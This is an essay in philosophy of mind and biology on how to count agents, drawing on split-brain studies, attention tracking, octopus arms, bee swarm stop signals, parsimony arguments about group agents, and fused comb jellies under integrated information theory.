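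Every patient researchers have tested can also report, aloud or with either hand, whether and where something appeared anywhere in the visual field. Patients who told earlier experimenters that they saw nothing may have meant only that they couldn't identify what had appeared. But most patients still can't say whether two shapes on opposite sides of the visual field are the same. So their responses seem mostly unified even though their perception seems mostly split.

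The replies to Pinto and colleagues focused on how the hemispheres manage this. Corballis, Corballis, Berlucchi and Marzi pointed to deeper brain connections that the operation leaves intact. Volz and Gazzaniga instead proposed cross-cueing. In the years since surgery, patients may have developed tiny eye or face movements that carry information from one hemisphere to the other without an observer noticing. Each hemisphere may also have some control over the arm on its own side, although nobody has shown that it can guide that hand purposefully by itself.

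These explanations fit the same behaviour but suggest different numbers of agents. If the deeper connections coordinate the hemispheres, the surgeon has only thinned the link between two parts of one system. If cross-cueing does, the hemispheres coordinate through outward signals, roughly as Ana and Ben might by nodding at each other across a table. De Haan and colleagues add that the explanations could all be partly right, and that patients differ in which connections they have lost. This variation is a serious limitation because whole theories rest on a handful of patients.

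*Visual integration across fixation*, a more recent paper, reports two experiments with a single patient, DDC. He was very poor at matching two stimuli on opposite sides, yet felt confident that he was doing well. When the task forced him to work step by step, he could combine information from the two sides. The paper proposes that the hemispheres are connected by a fast, automatic route through the corpus callosum and a slow, deliberate one. If DDC has lost only the fast route, he is more like one person with a slow connection than like two people. But two people can also combine what they know if they take their time, so the result doesn't settle whether DDC is one person or two.

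Much of this dispute is about whether a patient has one consciousness or two, and an answer to that wouldn't automatically tell us how many agents there are. De Haan and colleagues do suggest an experiment that bears directly on agency. A patient would repeatedly choose one of four options and indicate the choice only by imagining something, and a scanner would try to read the choice from each hemisphere separately. Two unbiased, independent choosers would agree ten times in a row only about once in a million attempts:

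(1/4)¹⁰ ≈ 0.00000095

Frequent disagreement between the hemispheres would be good evidence of two decision-makers. Agreement would be weaker evidence of a single one, because after decades in the same head, two hemispheres might well share a habit of picking the first option.

De Haan and colleagues also take seriously the possibility that there is no whole number of agents, or that two agents share some experiences and decisions but not others. This would fit Jennings's idea of a less unified self.

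### Tracking moving objects with an intact brain

People with intact brains also seem to have two separate supplies of attention for some tasks, which matters if split-brain patients are too unusual to test the criterion on. When several identical objects move around a screen, most people can keep track of up to four. *Independent Resources for Attentional Tracking in the Left and Right Visual Hemifields* (Alvarez and Cavanagh, 2005) reports that people could track twice as many targets when these were divided between the left and right halves of the visual field as when they were all in the same half.

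*Transfer of Learning between Hemifields in Multiple Object Tracking* describes the set-up. The screen had four quarters, and objects moved in two of them at a time, either one on each side or both on the same side. In simplified form, the two possibilities predict the following for someone who has to track four targets:

| Position of the targets | One capacity of four | Two capacities of two |
|---|---|---|
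| Two left, two right | Tracks 4 | Tracks 4 |
| All four on one side | Tracks 4 | Tracks 2 |

The results look like those in the right-hand column. Alvarez and Cavanagh conclude that there can't be a single focus of attention, even one that jumps quickly from target to target. Two extra targets on the right take almost nothing away from the targets on the left, just as the closer mouse took no attention from the dog after we cut the cat's attention in two. By the criterion, anyone who follows dots on both sides of a screen is two agents, which nobody believes.

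A defender of the criterion could question the evidence. Strong and Alvarez (2020), in *Hemifield-specific control of spatial attention and working memory*, concede that doing better with targets on both sides doesn't prove that each side has its own control of attention. They test whether performance drops when targets cross from one side to the other, as we would expect if a different system had to take over. Popovkina (2023) describes the evidence for independence as mixed across tasks but most consistent for tracking, where people can follow nearly twice as many targets when these are split between the two sides. Since the number doesn't quite double, there could be a small trade-off between the sides, and perhaps only one loosely connected pool of attention. But there was also a small trade-off between Ana's phone and Ben's book, even though Ana and Ben are two people.

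The variation between tasks is a problem for treating each pool of attention as an agent. Alvarez, Gill and Cavanagh (2012), in *Anatomical constraints on attention*, note that the two halves of the visual field select targets independently in tracking, but that earlier work didn't find this in visual search. If each pool were an agent, the same woman would be two agents while she tracked moving dots and one agent a minute later, when she looked for a red square.

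### Competition to control action

The best way to repair the criterion is to separate the capacity to process information, which the tracking experiments measure, from control over what the body does. Both can be scarce. The woman watching the dots may have spare capacity on the right when her capacity on the left is used up, but she gives one answer, and an instruction to follow only the blue dots changes what she does on both sides. If a fire alarm goes off, she stops tracking altogether. What she tracks on the left and on the right still has to compete to guide one set of limbs.

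Like our definition of a pool in the classroom example, the repaired criterion counts only this last competition. Someone with two supplies of attention can therefore still be one agent. This is close to Wu's view that we would need attention even if our processing capacity were unlimited. The criterion also gives the right answer for ordinary people in tracking experiments, and it treats most split-brain patients as one agent because their responses are largely unified.

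If agents are counted by the control of action, however, the number of items that people can track or search is little guide to how many agents there are. Even if Luck's result is correct and two searches run side by side, the patient is still one agent as long as both searches feed into the same decisions. Attention is then a clue to how the agent works inside, and we have to look at behaviour to count agents.

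Competition over action also doesn't always pick out a single, undivided agent. A learner driver and her instructor can compete to control the same car if it has two sets of pedals. They are plainly two agents, though they may also form a composite one during the lesson. If cross-cueing explains the unity of split-brain patients, their hemispheres might be in a similar position, but permanently. We can use the repaired criterion to establish that there is an agent at the level of the whole body, but not to rule out others inside it.

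### Octopus arms

An octopus seems a promising place to find agents inside an agent. Only a third of its neurons are in the central nervous system (Zullo, Gutnick and colleagues, 2020, *Octopus Vulgaris Uses Proprioceptive and Tactile Information*). The rest are in the periphery, including the eight arms, each of which has many sensory receptors. Early researchers wondered how much of what the arms feel reaches the brain. If each arm senses, decides and moves for itself, we might count nine agents, one for each arm and one for the brain.

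Gutnick, Byrne and colleagues (2011), in *Octopus vulgaris uses visual information to determine the location of its arm*, tested whether an octopus's brain could direct a single arm. They built a maze with three compartments and visibly marked the correct one, which the octopus had to reach with just one arm. The octopus learned to do this, and they describe the result as the first evidence that the animal can guide one arm in a complex movement to a particular place. They explain that there had been some reason to doubt this, because recordings from the octopus's higher motor centres had found no clear map of its body.

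An arm has no eyes, so something outside it must have used the visual mark. It is less clear how much the arm contributed. NeuroDojo (2011), a science blog, points out that in some octopus movements the arm carries out a command from the brain with little adjustment to what it touches. Gutnick and colleagues suspected that sight and touch worked together in the maze but had no strong evidence for this. The blog suggests testing this by moving the food after the octopus has started to reach, or by letting the animal see it only briefly.

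In later experiments, octopuses learned to solve two kinds of maze with a single arm, using how the arm moved or what it felt rather than sight. OIST's *Do octopuses' arms have a mind of their own?*, an account by the Japanese institute involved in the work, reports that once the animals had learned the correct choice, they could make it with arms they hadn't used before. An untrained arm could hardly have learned the answer by itself, so the brain must have learned it and made it available to the other arms. Zullo and colleagues conclude that the arms have a great capacity to act independently but that the brain also has considerable control over them.

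The brain's control also extends to which arm an octopus uses. *Octopus arm choice is strongly influenced by eye use* (2006) describes seven octopuses exploring plastic objects. The eye an animal was using strongly influenced which arm it reached out with.

All this counts against nine wholly separate agents, but it doesn't show that the arms aren't agents at all. Barandiaran and colleagues allow for sub-agents that respond to the larger agent, and an arm that takes directions from the brain while working out its own grip could be one. To qualify, it would need goals of its own, not just local processing. Kenton's test might help. We could change the effect of a movement in a way that only the arm could detect, and see whether the arm moved differently without help from the brain. If it followed the same reflex regardless, it would be more like a thermostat than an agent.

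The mazes are also poor tests of shared attention, because they let the octopus use only one arm at a time. A better test would give two arms separate puzzles. If making one puzzle harder slowed the other arm down, the arms would be drawing on a common supply of attention. If it didn't, we would know only that they had separate capacities, as the left and right halves of the visual field do. We would still need to see what happens when one arm pulls towards food and another towards shelter. The animal has only one body to move, and whatever settles that conflict is the best candidate for the agent we call the octopus.

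### Scouts and stop signals

In a swarm of bees, no central brain settles such conflicts. A scout that likes a hollow tree recruits others by dancing for it, but recruitment alone might leave two equally popular sites competing indefinitely. *Stop Signals Provide Cross Inhibition in Collective Decision-Making by Honeybee Swarms* (Seeley et al., 2011) shows that scouts also suppress one another's dances. A scout butts her head against a dancer and gives a brief vibration, called a stop signal. One signal usually has no immediate effect, but the more a dancer receives, the more likely she is to stop dancing.

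Seeley et al. put two swarms, one at a time, on an island with no natural nest holes and offered each swarm two identical boxes. They marked scouts at one box with pink paint and scouts at the other with yellow. While the swarms were choosing, dancers received 213 stop signals from scouts with the other colour and only 24 from scouts with their own. Once a swarm had chosen and was preparing to leave, the bias disappeared, with 185 signals from the other colour and 210 from the same one. Stopping every dance was useful by then because it helped get all the scouts back to the cluster before it flew.

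Two more swarms had only one box to consider. During the choice, 26% of 38 dancers in these swarms received stop signals, compared with 66% of 74 dancers in the swarms with two boxes. That is what we would expect if the signals serve mainly to suppress support for a rival site.

Suppose 60 scouts dance for the pink box and 40 for the yellow (the numbers are invented), and every scout is equally likely to give a signal. If scouts signal only to rivals, each pink dancer faces 40 possible signallers and each yellow dancer faces 60, so the yellow group loses dancers at a faster rate and the pink group's lead can grow. If scouts signal to anyone, every dancer faces about 100 possible signallers, and the larger group gains no such advantage.

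Seeley et al. found the same difference in a mathematical model based on the bees' behaviour. When the sites were equally good, indiscriminate signals left the swarm deadlocked, but signals aimed at rivals broke the deadlock if they were frequent enough, and the swarm settled on one site at random. The model predicted that the swarm would choose the better site if the difference in quality was large enough. The island experiment couldn't test that prediction because its boxes were identical.

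Seeley et al. compare this to models of decision-making in primate brains, in which groups of neurons build up evidence for different options and inhibit one another until one group reaches a threshold. On a purely functional definition, the spread of scouts across sites is a form of attention. Dances send more scouts to inspect some sites than others, which selects information for further processing, and the outcome controls where the swarm goes. The sites also share a pool in the repaired sense, since the cluster can fly to only one of them and each site's supporters reduce support for the others.

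Watzl would presumably say that what a swarm does only resembles attention, because for him attention orders a subject's mental states by priority, and we have no independent reason to think a swarm has mental states. Wu's gumball sorter, which selects without attending, raises a similar doubt. These objections depend on whether a swarm could be a subject, which is close to the question we were trying to answer by looking at its attention.

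Regardless of that question, a cat's attention has to serve all its aims, whereas the scouts in these experiments were all working on the same choice. Honeybees also use stop signals for other purposes, such as discouraging visits to a dangerous feeding place, and *Hive Minded* suggests that the senders in a feeding experiment probably didn't know about the change in food quality that the colony was responding to. But to show that a colony has something like a general supply of attention, we would need to find that working on one problem leaves it with fewer or less sensitive bees for another.

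The swarm can settle on one site even though no bee needs to compare the two, which makes it a better candidate for a composite agent than the junction with its traffic lights. The bees produce the competition themselves, and it usually ends in a move that serves them. Each scout still has her own attention, so any swarm-level agent would exist in addition to the bees. It might also be short-lived. In the model's deadlock, the two groups of scouts keep competing without either winning, and Seeley et al. expect a swarm that takes off in that state to have trouble staying together.

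## The parsimony objection to layered agents

Parsimony is the principle that we shouldn't posit more things, or more kinds of thing, than an explanation needs. If each bee in a swarm of 10,000 is an agent and the swarm is too, there are 10,001 agents. But someone who counted only the bees could still describe every dance, every stop signal and the final flight, so parsimony seems to favour not counting the swarm as an agent.

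There are three versions of the objection:

- Number: nested agents multiply entities, because we have to count the whole as well as its parts.
- Idleness: once we have explained what the parts do, there is nothing left for the whole to explain.
- Instability: if an agent appears or vanishes when someone redraws a boundary, it looks like a feature of the description rather than of the world.

An answer to one need not answer the others. The swarm might add only one to the count and still be idle.

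### Counting wholes as well as parts

The number of agents we add depends on which groups qualify. Ten bees can form 1,013 groups of two or more, and for 10,000 bees the number of possible groups has more than 3,000 digits. But any reasonable test for composite agents excludes nearly all of these groups. If only the whole swarm qualifies, we add one agent to the 10,000 bees. Integrated information theory, a theory of consciousness, is stricter, since it allows only one of several overlapping candidates to exist.

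It also matters whether we are counting things or kinds of thing. Sprevak and Statham (2015), in *Group minds and explanatory simplicity*, point out that someone who credits Microsoft with beliefs is claiming that the company has the same kind of state as its employees, and so isn't adding a new kind of state to the world. The philosopher David Lewis thought that only the number of kinds matters.

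Sometimes, though, the number of things seems to matter too. Sprevak and Statham discuss an example from Daniel Nolan. Some energy seemed to go missing in beta decay, a form of radioactivity, and Wolfgang Pauli proposed that an unseen particle, the neutrino, carried it away. A million neutrinos, each with a millionth of the energy, would have fitted the data equally well, but it was surely reasonable to posit only one.

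Sprevak and Statham reply that we can't count beliefs the way we count neutrinos. Someone who believes that her house has six rooms is also disposed to agree that it has fewer than seven, fewer than eight, and so on without end. If Microsoft's employees already have infinitely many beliefs, adding the company's beliefs doesn't increase the total. But this argument proves too much, because the beliefs of an invisible adviser in every office wouldn't increase the total either, and we would still have good reason not to posit those beliefs.

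Jonathan Schaffer has a better reply. Ockham's razor is traditionally the rule that we should not multiply entities without necessity. Schaffer proposes changing it to "Do not multiply fundamental entities without necessity" (quoted in Baron and Tallant 2018, *Do not revise Ockham's razor without necessity*). Something is fundamental, roughly, if it doesn't exist because of anything more basic.

Schaffer calls his version of Occam's Razor the Laser. Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra, in *The Razor and the Laser*, trace it to a distinction between what exists according to a theory and what counts against the theory. Under the Laser, things that exist because of more basic things don't count against a theory, just as someone who buys two gloves doesn't pay extra for the pair.

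Fiddaman and Rodriguez-Pereyra argue against the Laser, as do Baron and Tallant, and *Why Ockham's Razor should be preferred to the Laser* presents two cases that Ockham's Razor is supposed to handle better. An example of our own shows why someone might object. Suppose that one burglar is enough to explain a burglary, but a detective suggests that there was a second who did nothing. If people exist because of the particles they are made of, and those particles would have existed anyway in some other arrangement, the Laser seems to let the detective add the second burglar without making the theory less parsimonious.

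A second burglar would require the particles to have been arranged differently, whereas calling the swarm an agent doesn't imply that anything about the bees is different. Sprevak and Statham make a similar point about Microsoft. Any explanation in terms of its employees already has to describe the departments and rules that coordinate them, and someone who credits the company with a mind is saying that this organisation amounts to one. So even under the older rule, it is doubtful that the swarm is an extra thing in the way the second burglar is.

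But a composite agent adds nothing to the world beyond its parts and their arrangement only if these determine everything about it. Steward's agents would add something, because she denies that an animal's parts determine everything it does. Anyone who said the same about a swarm would be positing a new source of change, and would need evidence for it.

Coming free doesn't make something useful, either. The pair of gloves exists, but it doesn't keep anyone warmer than the two gloves do.

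### Nothing left to explain

In *Against Group Cognitive States*, Robert Rupert argues that group minds are idle in this way. He asks whether Microsoft itself can literally intend to develop a new operating system. Suppose the company hires Sally for the project. Committee members voted to hire her, and somebody sent her a letter. Once we know what these people thought and did, an intention belonging to Microsoft explains nothing further. Rupert tentatively concludes that groups have no beliefs or intentions of their own unless these explain something that nothing else does, or we have some independent reason to believe in them.

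He allows that "Microsoft intends to develop a new operating system" could be true because of facts about Microsoft's employees. Similarly, the average American family had about 3.14 members according to the 2000 census, although no actual family had 3.14 members.

Rupert also considers a case from biology. If 80% of the food is at one site and 20% at another, roughly 80% of the animals often end up at the first site, as if the group had worked out how to share the food efficiently. But an individual great tit already divides its visits between sites in proportion to the food it has found at each. If we release a hundred great tits, we get the group's distribution just by adding up what each bird does.

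The bees are a harder case, because their choice of a home depends on how the scouts affect one another. But Rupert could still explain that choice by the scouts and their interactions alone, without attributing a goal to the swarm.

An obvious worry is that this argument would also rule out Sally's beliefs, since her neurons presumably explain everything she does. Rupert replies that each of us has first-person evidence of having a mind. He also thinks psychology describes patterns that we couldn't naturally express in terms of neurons, which justifies positing beliefs as a new kind of thing. Microsoft's intention, by contrast, is supposed to be the same kind of thing as its employees' intentions. Once we accept a kind of thing, he says, we shouldn't posit more instances of it than we need.

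This reply creates a problem for Levin, because the more alike the layers are, the easier it is to argue that we need only one of them. If Sally's cells are agents in the same sense as she is, her agency is another instance of a kind we have already accepted, and Rupert's rule may make it redundant. Rupert can avoid this result by denying that cells have cognitive states, but Levin can't, and neither can Kulveit if he wants a theory in which wholes and parts are the same type of thing.

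Rupert considers the possibility that groups have minds simply because they have the right structure. In physics, a rock has a mass even if the masses of its parts account for all its effects. Perhaps a good theory of cognition would attribute beliefs to Microsoft in the same way. He answers that typical groups are built too differently from people. Sally flips a light switch by reaching for it, and her reaching depends on a fairly independent motor routine, whereas a company acts through the actions of people.

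However, a motor routine works by making muscle cells contract. If Levin is right that cells are agents, Sally also acts through the actions of other agents, and the contrast with Microsoft is less sharp than Rupert suggests.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Jaegwon Kim argued that a higher-level cause is redundant if a lower-level one is sufficient. Suppose Sally wants coffee and walks to the kitchen. Her desire depends on the state of her brain, and that brain state is enough to make her walk. Unless her walking has two separate sufficient causes, her desire either reduces to the brain state or doesn't cause her to walk. Kim concluded that beliefs and desires must reduce to physical states if they are to cause anything.

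Kim's argument doesn't rule out a swarm having effects that no single bee could have. Applied to the swarm, the argument would be that if the bees' movements are enough to carry the cluster to a hollow tree, the swarm's goal of getting there seems to have nothing left to cause. But Kim was comparing two states of the same person, whereas the bees are parts of the swarm. He accepted that a whole can have causal powers that none of its parts has, as a ten-kilogram table does.

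The parsimony objection does count against treating the swarm's goal as a further cause, in addition to the bees and their interactions. A defender of layered agents can give up that idea and still hold that the swarm is an agent, just as we can say that a table dented the floor without thinking that its weight adds to the combined weight of its parts.

Rupert (2019), in *Group Minds and Natural Kinds*, also thinks that Kim's argument fits groups poorly, but for a different reason. The argument concerns the relation between different families of properties, such as the mental and the physical, whereas people who believe in group minds claim that groups and individuals have the same kind of mental state. Rupert therefore relies on the rule against positing unnecessary instances of one kind, not on competition between causes at different levels.

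### Three judges and one verdict

Christian List and Philip Pettit answer the charge of idleness by arguing that we can't work out a group's judgment on a proposition just from its members' judgments on that proposition.

Suppose three judges have to decide whether a defendant broke a contract. Let p be the claim that the contract forbade a certain action, and q the claim that the defendant did it. All three agree that the defendant is liable if and only if both claims are true.

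| | p | q | p and q |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the majority accepts p, accepts q and rejects "p and q". List and Pettit (2001), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, prove that the problem is general. Suppose a group's method works for any consistent opinions its members might have, treats all members equally, and settles every claim by the same rule, using only the members' opinions on that claim. Such a method cannot guarantee that the group's judgments on connected claims like these will be complete and consistent.

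The court can stay consistent by voting only on p and q and drawing the conclusion that follows. It will then find the defendant liable, although two of the three judges disagree. Moen explains why this is supposed to show that a group can be an agent in its own right. To be rational, the group may have to form judgments that few or none of its members hold, so it seems those judgments must belong to the group.

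How the judges would vote on liability doesn't even determine the court's decision. In a second hypothetical court, Judge 1 accepts both claims, while Judges 2 and 3 accept p but reject q. Each judge has the same opinion on "p and q" as before, but the majority now rejects q, so the court finds the defendant not liable. As *Group agency and supervenience* puts it, the group's judgment depends on its members' sets of judgments across many propositions.

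Rupert can accept all of this and still deny that the court is an agent. To predict either verdict, we need to know what each judge thinks about p and q and which voting rule the court uses. Once we know this, no further fact about the court's mind would improve our prediction.

We can use the same information to see how to change the verdict. In the first court, the defence should persuade Judge 2 that p is false. The court would then reject p by two votes to one and find for the defendant. Persuading Judge 2 that the defendant isn't liable would gain nothing, because he already thinks so. Rupert makes this point about lobbying in general. A lobbyist can use List and Pettit's own procedures for keeping a group consistent to work out which members to approach and which questions to raise.

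Rupert adds that judges have opinions about procedure as well as the case. A judge may think the defendant isn't liable but also that the court should accept whatever follows from its votes on p and q. Rupert imagines an appeal court that unanimously upholds a conviction although none of its judges believes the accused is guilty. One judge might be following precedent, while another fears a riot if the accused goes free. We can explain the decision by the judges' own reasons, without attributing a belief to the court.

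Other critics agree that the three-judge case proves less than it seems to. *How to Be a Redundant Realist* (2012) argues that a group's belief could depend on its members having some weaker attitude to the same claim. Judge 2, for example, might be willing to let "the defendant is liable" stand as the court's view without believing it. *Is Distributed Cognition Group Level Cognition?* argues that when a group solves a problem, there need only be several agents producing one outcome. If three people carry a piano upstairs, we don't need to count the group as a fourth agent to explain how it got there.

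Pettit holds in *Group Agents are Not Expressive, Pragmatic or Theoretical Fictions* that group agents have an indispensable role in theories of the social world. He and List say in *Group Agency* that we have little chance of keeping track of a group's dispositions if we think only about individuals. That is hard to believe of a group as small as three judges, though it is more plausible for a company the size of Microsoft.

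In Sprevak and Statham's example, an employee finds a file on a hard drive and tells her colleagues about it. To explain this at the individual level, we have to describe how she read the file, understood it and passed on what it said. At the group level, we can just say that the company retrieved something from its memory. Rupert's argument therefore shows that we don't need the company's mind as an extra cause, but it doesn't show that we can do without it when we want a short explanation.

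However, an explanation can be short because it leaves things out. For example, "The company did something" is very short but almost useless. To judge whether a composite agent is worth positing, we have to count the details that positing it fails to predict as well as the words it saves.

### Agents as patterns in behaviour

According to the instability objection, composite agents reflect our habits of description. If we draw a boundary around the scouts and leave out the resting bees, we seem to replace one composite agent with another, although no bee has moved. Gardner and Baulin (2025), in *Is the 'Agent' Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?*, raise a similar doubt about AI research. They suggest that calling a system an agent may often be a convenient way for people to interpret it rather than a scientific necessity, and that we tend to look for objects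 with borders.

But some ways of drawing a boundary are mistakes. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, accepts that what counts as an agent depends on the chosen description, and measures how much a system's choices affect what happens outside it. A system with only one possible action scores 0 bits. In another test, an outside schedule causes the changes. The system scores 1 bit if we wrongly treat the schedule as its own choice, and 0 bits if we model the schedule correctly.

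Tsiokos also tests whether the objects in a coarse description remain stable when their finer details change. In one simulation, every coarse label failed the test when the system couldn't repair itself, and none failed when it could. This supports the idea that self-maintenance can make a boundary more than an observer's choice, although the simulated world was very simple.

Dennett offers a more general reply in his 1991 paper "Real Patterns". He thinks a pattern is real if it lets us describe the data more briefly than by listing every item. For instance, we can describe in a few words a string of a thousand digits that alternates between 0 and 1, but we usually can't do this for a thousand coin tosses. On this view, an agent is real if positing it lets us describe what happens more briefly.

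We can turn this into a calculation:

total length = bits needed to describe the agents + bits needed to record what they leave unpredicted

Suppose that a raw record of an octopus's movements takes 1,000 bits. (The numbers are invented.) Describing the octopus as an agent with certain goals takes 50 bits. We can then predict many of its movements, and need only 700 bits to record the rest. Describing one of its arms as a nested agent with its own goals takes another 60 bits and reduces the remaining record from 700 bits to 680.

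| Description | Cost of the agents | Remaining record | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| The octopus | 50 | 700 | 750 |
| The octopus and its arm | 110 | 680 | 790 |

Positing the octopus as an agent saves 250 bits overall, so we accept it. Positing the arm as an agent takes 60 bits and saves only 20, so we reject it. We can factor any agent into sub-agents at will, but the same calculation rules these out because describing them uses bits without improving our predictions. It also counts against silly boundaries, such as an "agent" consisting of half an octopus and a nearby rock, which would take bits to describe and would predict very little.

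This only tests whether describing something as an agent improves on the other descriptions we have tried. Suppose we could describe the octopus as a bundle of reflexes in 100 bits and the remaining record in another 600. The total of 700 would beat the 750 we got by treating it as an agent. To show that the octopus is worth describing as an agent, we would have to compare that description with good ones that don't mention goals, as Orseau and colleagues do with their devices.

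### What the bit count depends on

The verdict on the arm depends partly on how long we watch. Suppose that the record becomes four times as long and each agent keeps helping at the same rate. We have to describe the agents only once, so the totals are now:

octopus alone: 50 + 2,800 = 2,850

octopus and arm: 110 + 2,720 = 2,830

We should now accept the arm as an agent, although nothing about it has changed. The shorter record contained too little evidence to justify the extra 60 bits, but we couldn't conclude from it that the arm wasn't an agent.

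The verdict also depends on the code, the system we use to turn descriptions into bits. If we had already studied many animals with semi-independent limbs, our code might have a short expression for this sort of arm, and describing it might take 15 bits instead of 60. Even with the original record, the total would be 50 + 15 + 680 = 745, so we would accept the arm.

Switching from one general-purpose code to another changes the length of the shortest description by at most a fixed number of bits, however long the record is. That number is roughly the length of the instructions for translating one code into the other. If the arm keeps saving bits at a steady rate, its savings will eventually outweigh any difference between the codes. But the instructions might be thousands of bits long, while a difference of only 40 bits decided the original case. With a short record, someone who wanted to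 accept or reject the arm could often find a code that gave the desired answer.

We also have to choose what to record, as with any measure of agency that depends on a frame. Describing an arm's goals probably won't help if we record only the animal's position on the sea floor, but it might if we record what every sucker does.

Dennett's standard is easier to meet than the one we used to reject the arm as an agent. He asks whether a pattern compresses the raw data, not whether it improves on the best description we already have. Describing the arm as an agent, without mentioning the octopus's goals, takes 60 bits and leaves a record of 900, for a total of 960. This is less than the 1,000 bits of raw data, so the arm is a real pattern. It becomes unnecessary only once we have posited the octopus, whose goals predict most of the same movements.

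This difference matters even more for the swarm. If we had accurate rules for how scouts dance, inspect sites and send stop signals, we could in principle work out how likely the swarm was to choose each hollow tree. Adding "the swarm wants a roomy cavity" would save us a great deal of calculation, but it wouldn't save any bits, because the bees' rules already imply whatever it correctly predicts. We should then leave the swarm out by the stricter standard, though it could still be a real pattern by Dennett's.

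The instability objection fails as a general argument because the observer does not decide whether a description compresses a given record in a given code. The objection still has some force when a small change of code or variables reverses the result. The number objection fails against any composite whose parts fully account for it.

The idleness objection still holds as a limit on when to posit composite agents. If we already have a good account of the parts, we need a reason to add the whole, and the three-judge case doesn't supply one. We do have a reason when we want to predict what Microsoft will do and can describe at most a few of its employees. Rupert can reply that this reflects only our ignorance of the employees. Dennett can answer that the pattern in the company's behavior would still exist if we knew everything about them.

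## Agents that merge, split and vanish

The bees in a swarm remain separate animals whether or not we count the swarm as an agent. But comb jellies, transparent sea creatures that look a little like jellyfish, can grow together into one body. In the summer of 2023, at the Marine Biological Laboratory in Woods Hole, Massachusetts, the biologist Kei Jokura noticed that one comb jelly in his catch was twice as big as the others and had two mouths. He and his colleagues worked out that it was two animals, and when they poked one, both contracted, as Zimmer (2024) reports in The New York Times.

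### Nine pairs out of ten

The team then tried to make more of these double animals and published the results in *Rapid physiological integration of fused ctenophores* (Jokura and colleagues, 2024). They trimmed a piece off each of two comb jellies and pinned the animals down with their wounds touching. According to Science News' *These sea creatures can fuse their bodies*, nine out of ten pairs fused overnight into continuous tissue.

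The jellies began to fuse after about 30 minutes, and an hour later hardly any boundary was left, reports JST, Japan's science and technology agency. After two hours, 90% of their contractions were synchronised according to JST, or 95% according to the press release. The researchers took one image per second, as Scientific American notes, so they could have missed delays of under a second between contractions. When they fed one animal, food particles ended up in the other's gut. Most pairs were still alive when the study ended three weeks later (Live Science's *Scientists accidentally find deep sea jelly creatures merged into single entity*).

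It is less clear whether their nerves joined. The Marine Biological Laboratory's *Comb Jellies Uniquely Evolved to Sense Their World* says only that it is possible. In most animals, neurons are separate cells that pass signals to one another, whereas the neurons in the nerve net under a comb jelly's skin seem to have merged into one continuous mesh (Jokura and Jékely, 2026, *Revisiting nerve nets*). Two such meshes might fuse where they touch, without growing new circuits. But nobody has seen a signal cross from one net to the other, and researchers don't yet have a way to film nerve activity in these animals.

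Signals may also spread through the skin, as they can in hydroids, which are relatives of jellyfish. If that happens in comb jellies, poking one could make both contract even if their nerves had never joined.

Fusion is probably very rare among wild comb jellies, because two injured animals would have to drift into each other. It is more common in some other sea animals. Colonies of the sea squirt *Botryllus schlosseri* can fuse on contact at any stage of life, according to *From seabed to sickbed*.

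A comb jelly keeps itself alive, swims and escapes from threats, so it plausibly meets the conditions for agency that Barandiaran and colleagues set. If there were two agents in the dish on the first evening, we could describe the fused animal the next morning in several ways. Perhaps both agents had ceased to exist and a new one had begun. Perhaps both persisted as parts of a composite agent, or one had taken over the other's body. Or perhaps there were still just two agents, now sharing a skin and a gut.

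The last description seems right for sea gooseberries, which are also comb jellies. The marine biologist Steven Haddock told Science News that he had seen them fuse after he collected them, but they didn't coordinate their movements, so a shared body isn't enough to make one agent.

Each of Jokura's comb jellies has an apical organ, which senses gravity and helps the animal steer, so a fused pair has two. Jokura would like to know which one controls the body at any given time, according to Advanced Science News' *Fused comb jellies share their secrets of regeneration*. If one organ always did, it would look as though one animal had taken over the other, but if they took turns, the pair would be more like the learner driver and her instructor.

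### Only the highest score exists

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed to explain consciousness, has a strict rule for such cases. The theory scores a system by how much it does as a whole beyond what its parts do separately. Roughly, we measure how far the system's present state constrains its past and future, then imagine cutting the system in two at the place where the cut would change that constraint least. The score is the size of that change.

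Both a whole and its parts can have scores. The exclusion rule says that, among overlapping candidates, only the one with the highest score exists as a unit. Here is how it would apply to a fused pair, with invented scores:

| | Loosely joined | More closely joined |
|---|---|---|
| Left half | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Right half | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Whole | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| What exists | The two halves | The whole only |

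The halves don't overlap, so both can exist, but neither can exist alongside the whole. A half that scores lower than the whole can still exist if the other half scores higher than the whole. If the left half scored 1.0, the whole 0.9 and the right half 0.6, the left half would exclude the whole, and nothing would then exclude the right half.

*From the Phenomenology to the Mechanisms of Consciousness* (Oizumi and colleagues, 2014) defends exclusion on grounds of parsimony. If one system accounts for an effect, we shouldn't also credit every larger and smaller system that overlaps it. When the fused animal flinches, we can't say that the left half, the right half and the whole each caused the movement. Rupert's version of parsimony always favours the members over the group, but the exclusion rule can favour either. The rule also answers the worry that agents appear and vanish when someone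 redraws a boundary, because the scores determine where the boundary is.

A system can have a high score without having goals, so the theory needs something more to become a theory of agency. Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) suggest how to supply it in *When is an action caused from within?*. They simulated creatures made of at most eight on-off units: two sensors, two motors and four hidden units. The creatures had to catch small falling blocks and avoid larger ones, and simulated natural selection improved them over 30,000 generations.

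Juel and colleagues then calculated what had caused each movement. In one case, knowing that a motor was off made it about 2.7 times as probable that a certain sensor and hidden unit had both been on a moment earlier, so they counted the state of those two units as the cause. They also traced the causes of the causes, up to 15 steps back. Some creatures had to do the same task with only one sensor, and only 11 of their 50 populations learned to do it well. In those 11, hidden units accounted for a larger share of the causes than in creatures with two sensors, and the chains of causes lasted longer. The creatures seem to have made up for the missing sensor by relying more on memory.

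This measures the extent to which an action comes from within, but the experimenters had already decided which units made up each creature. At the end of the paper, they consider a stricter definition, under which an agent must define and maintain its own stable causal borders, and its actions must originate inside them. They suggest using integrated information theory to locate the borders and their own analysis of causes to identify where actions come from, but they didn't test the combination. If we find an agent's borders this way, we also have to accept the theory's exclusion postulate, which means no agent can be part of another.

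On this view, the comb jellies were two agents until the score of the whole exceeded the scores of both halves. At that instant, both agents ceased to exist and one new agent began. Nobody knows whether this happened. Juel and colleagues used tiny simulated brains partly to make a complete analysis possible, and a comb jelly has far more than eight units. Synchrony doesn't settle the question, because two clocks set to the same time also strike together. An apical organ might even score higher than the whole animal around it. In that case, there would be two agents both before and after the fusion, and neither would ever have been a whole comb jelly.

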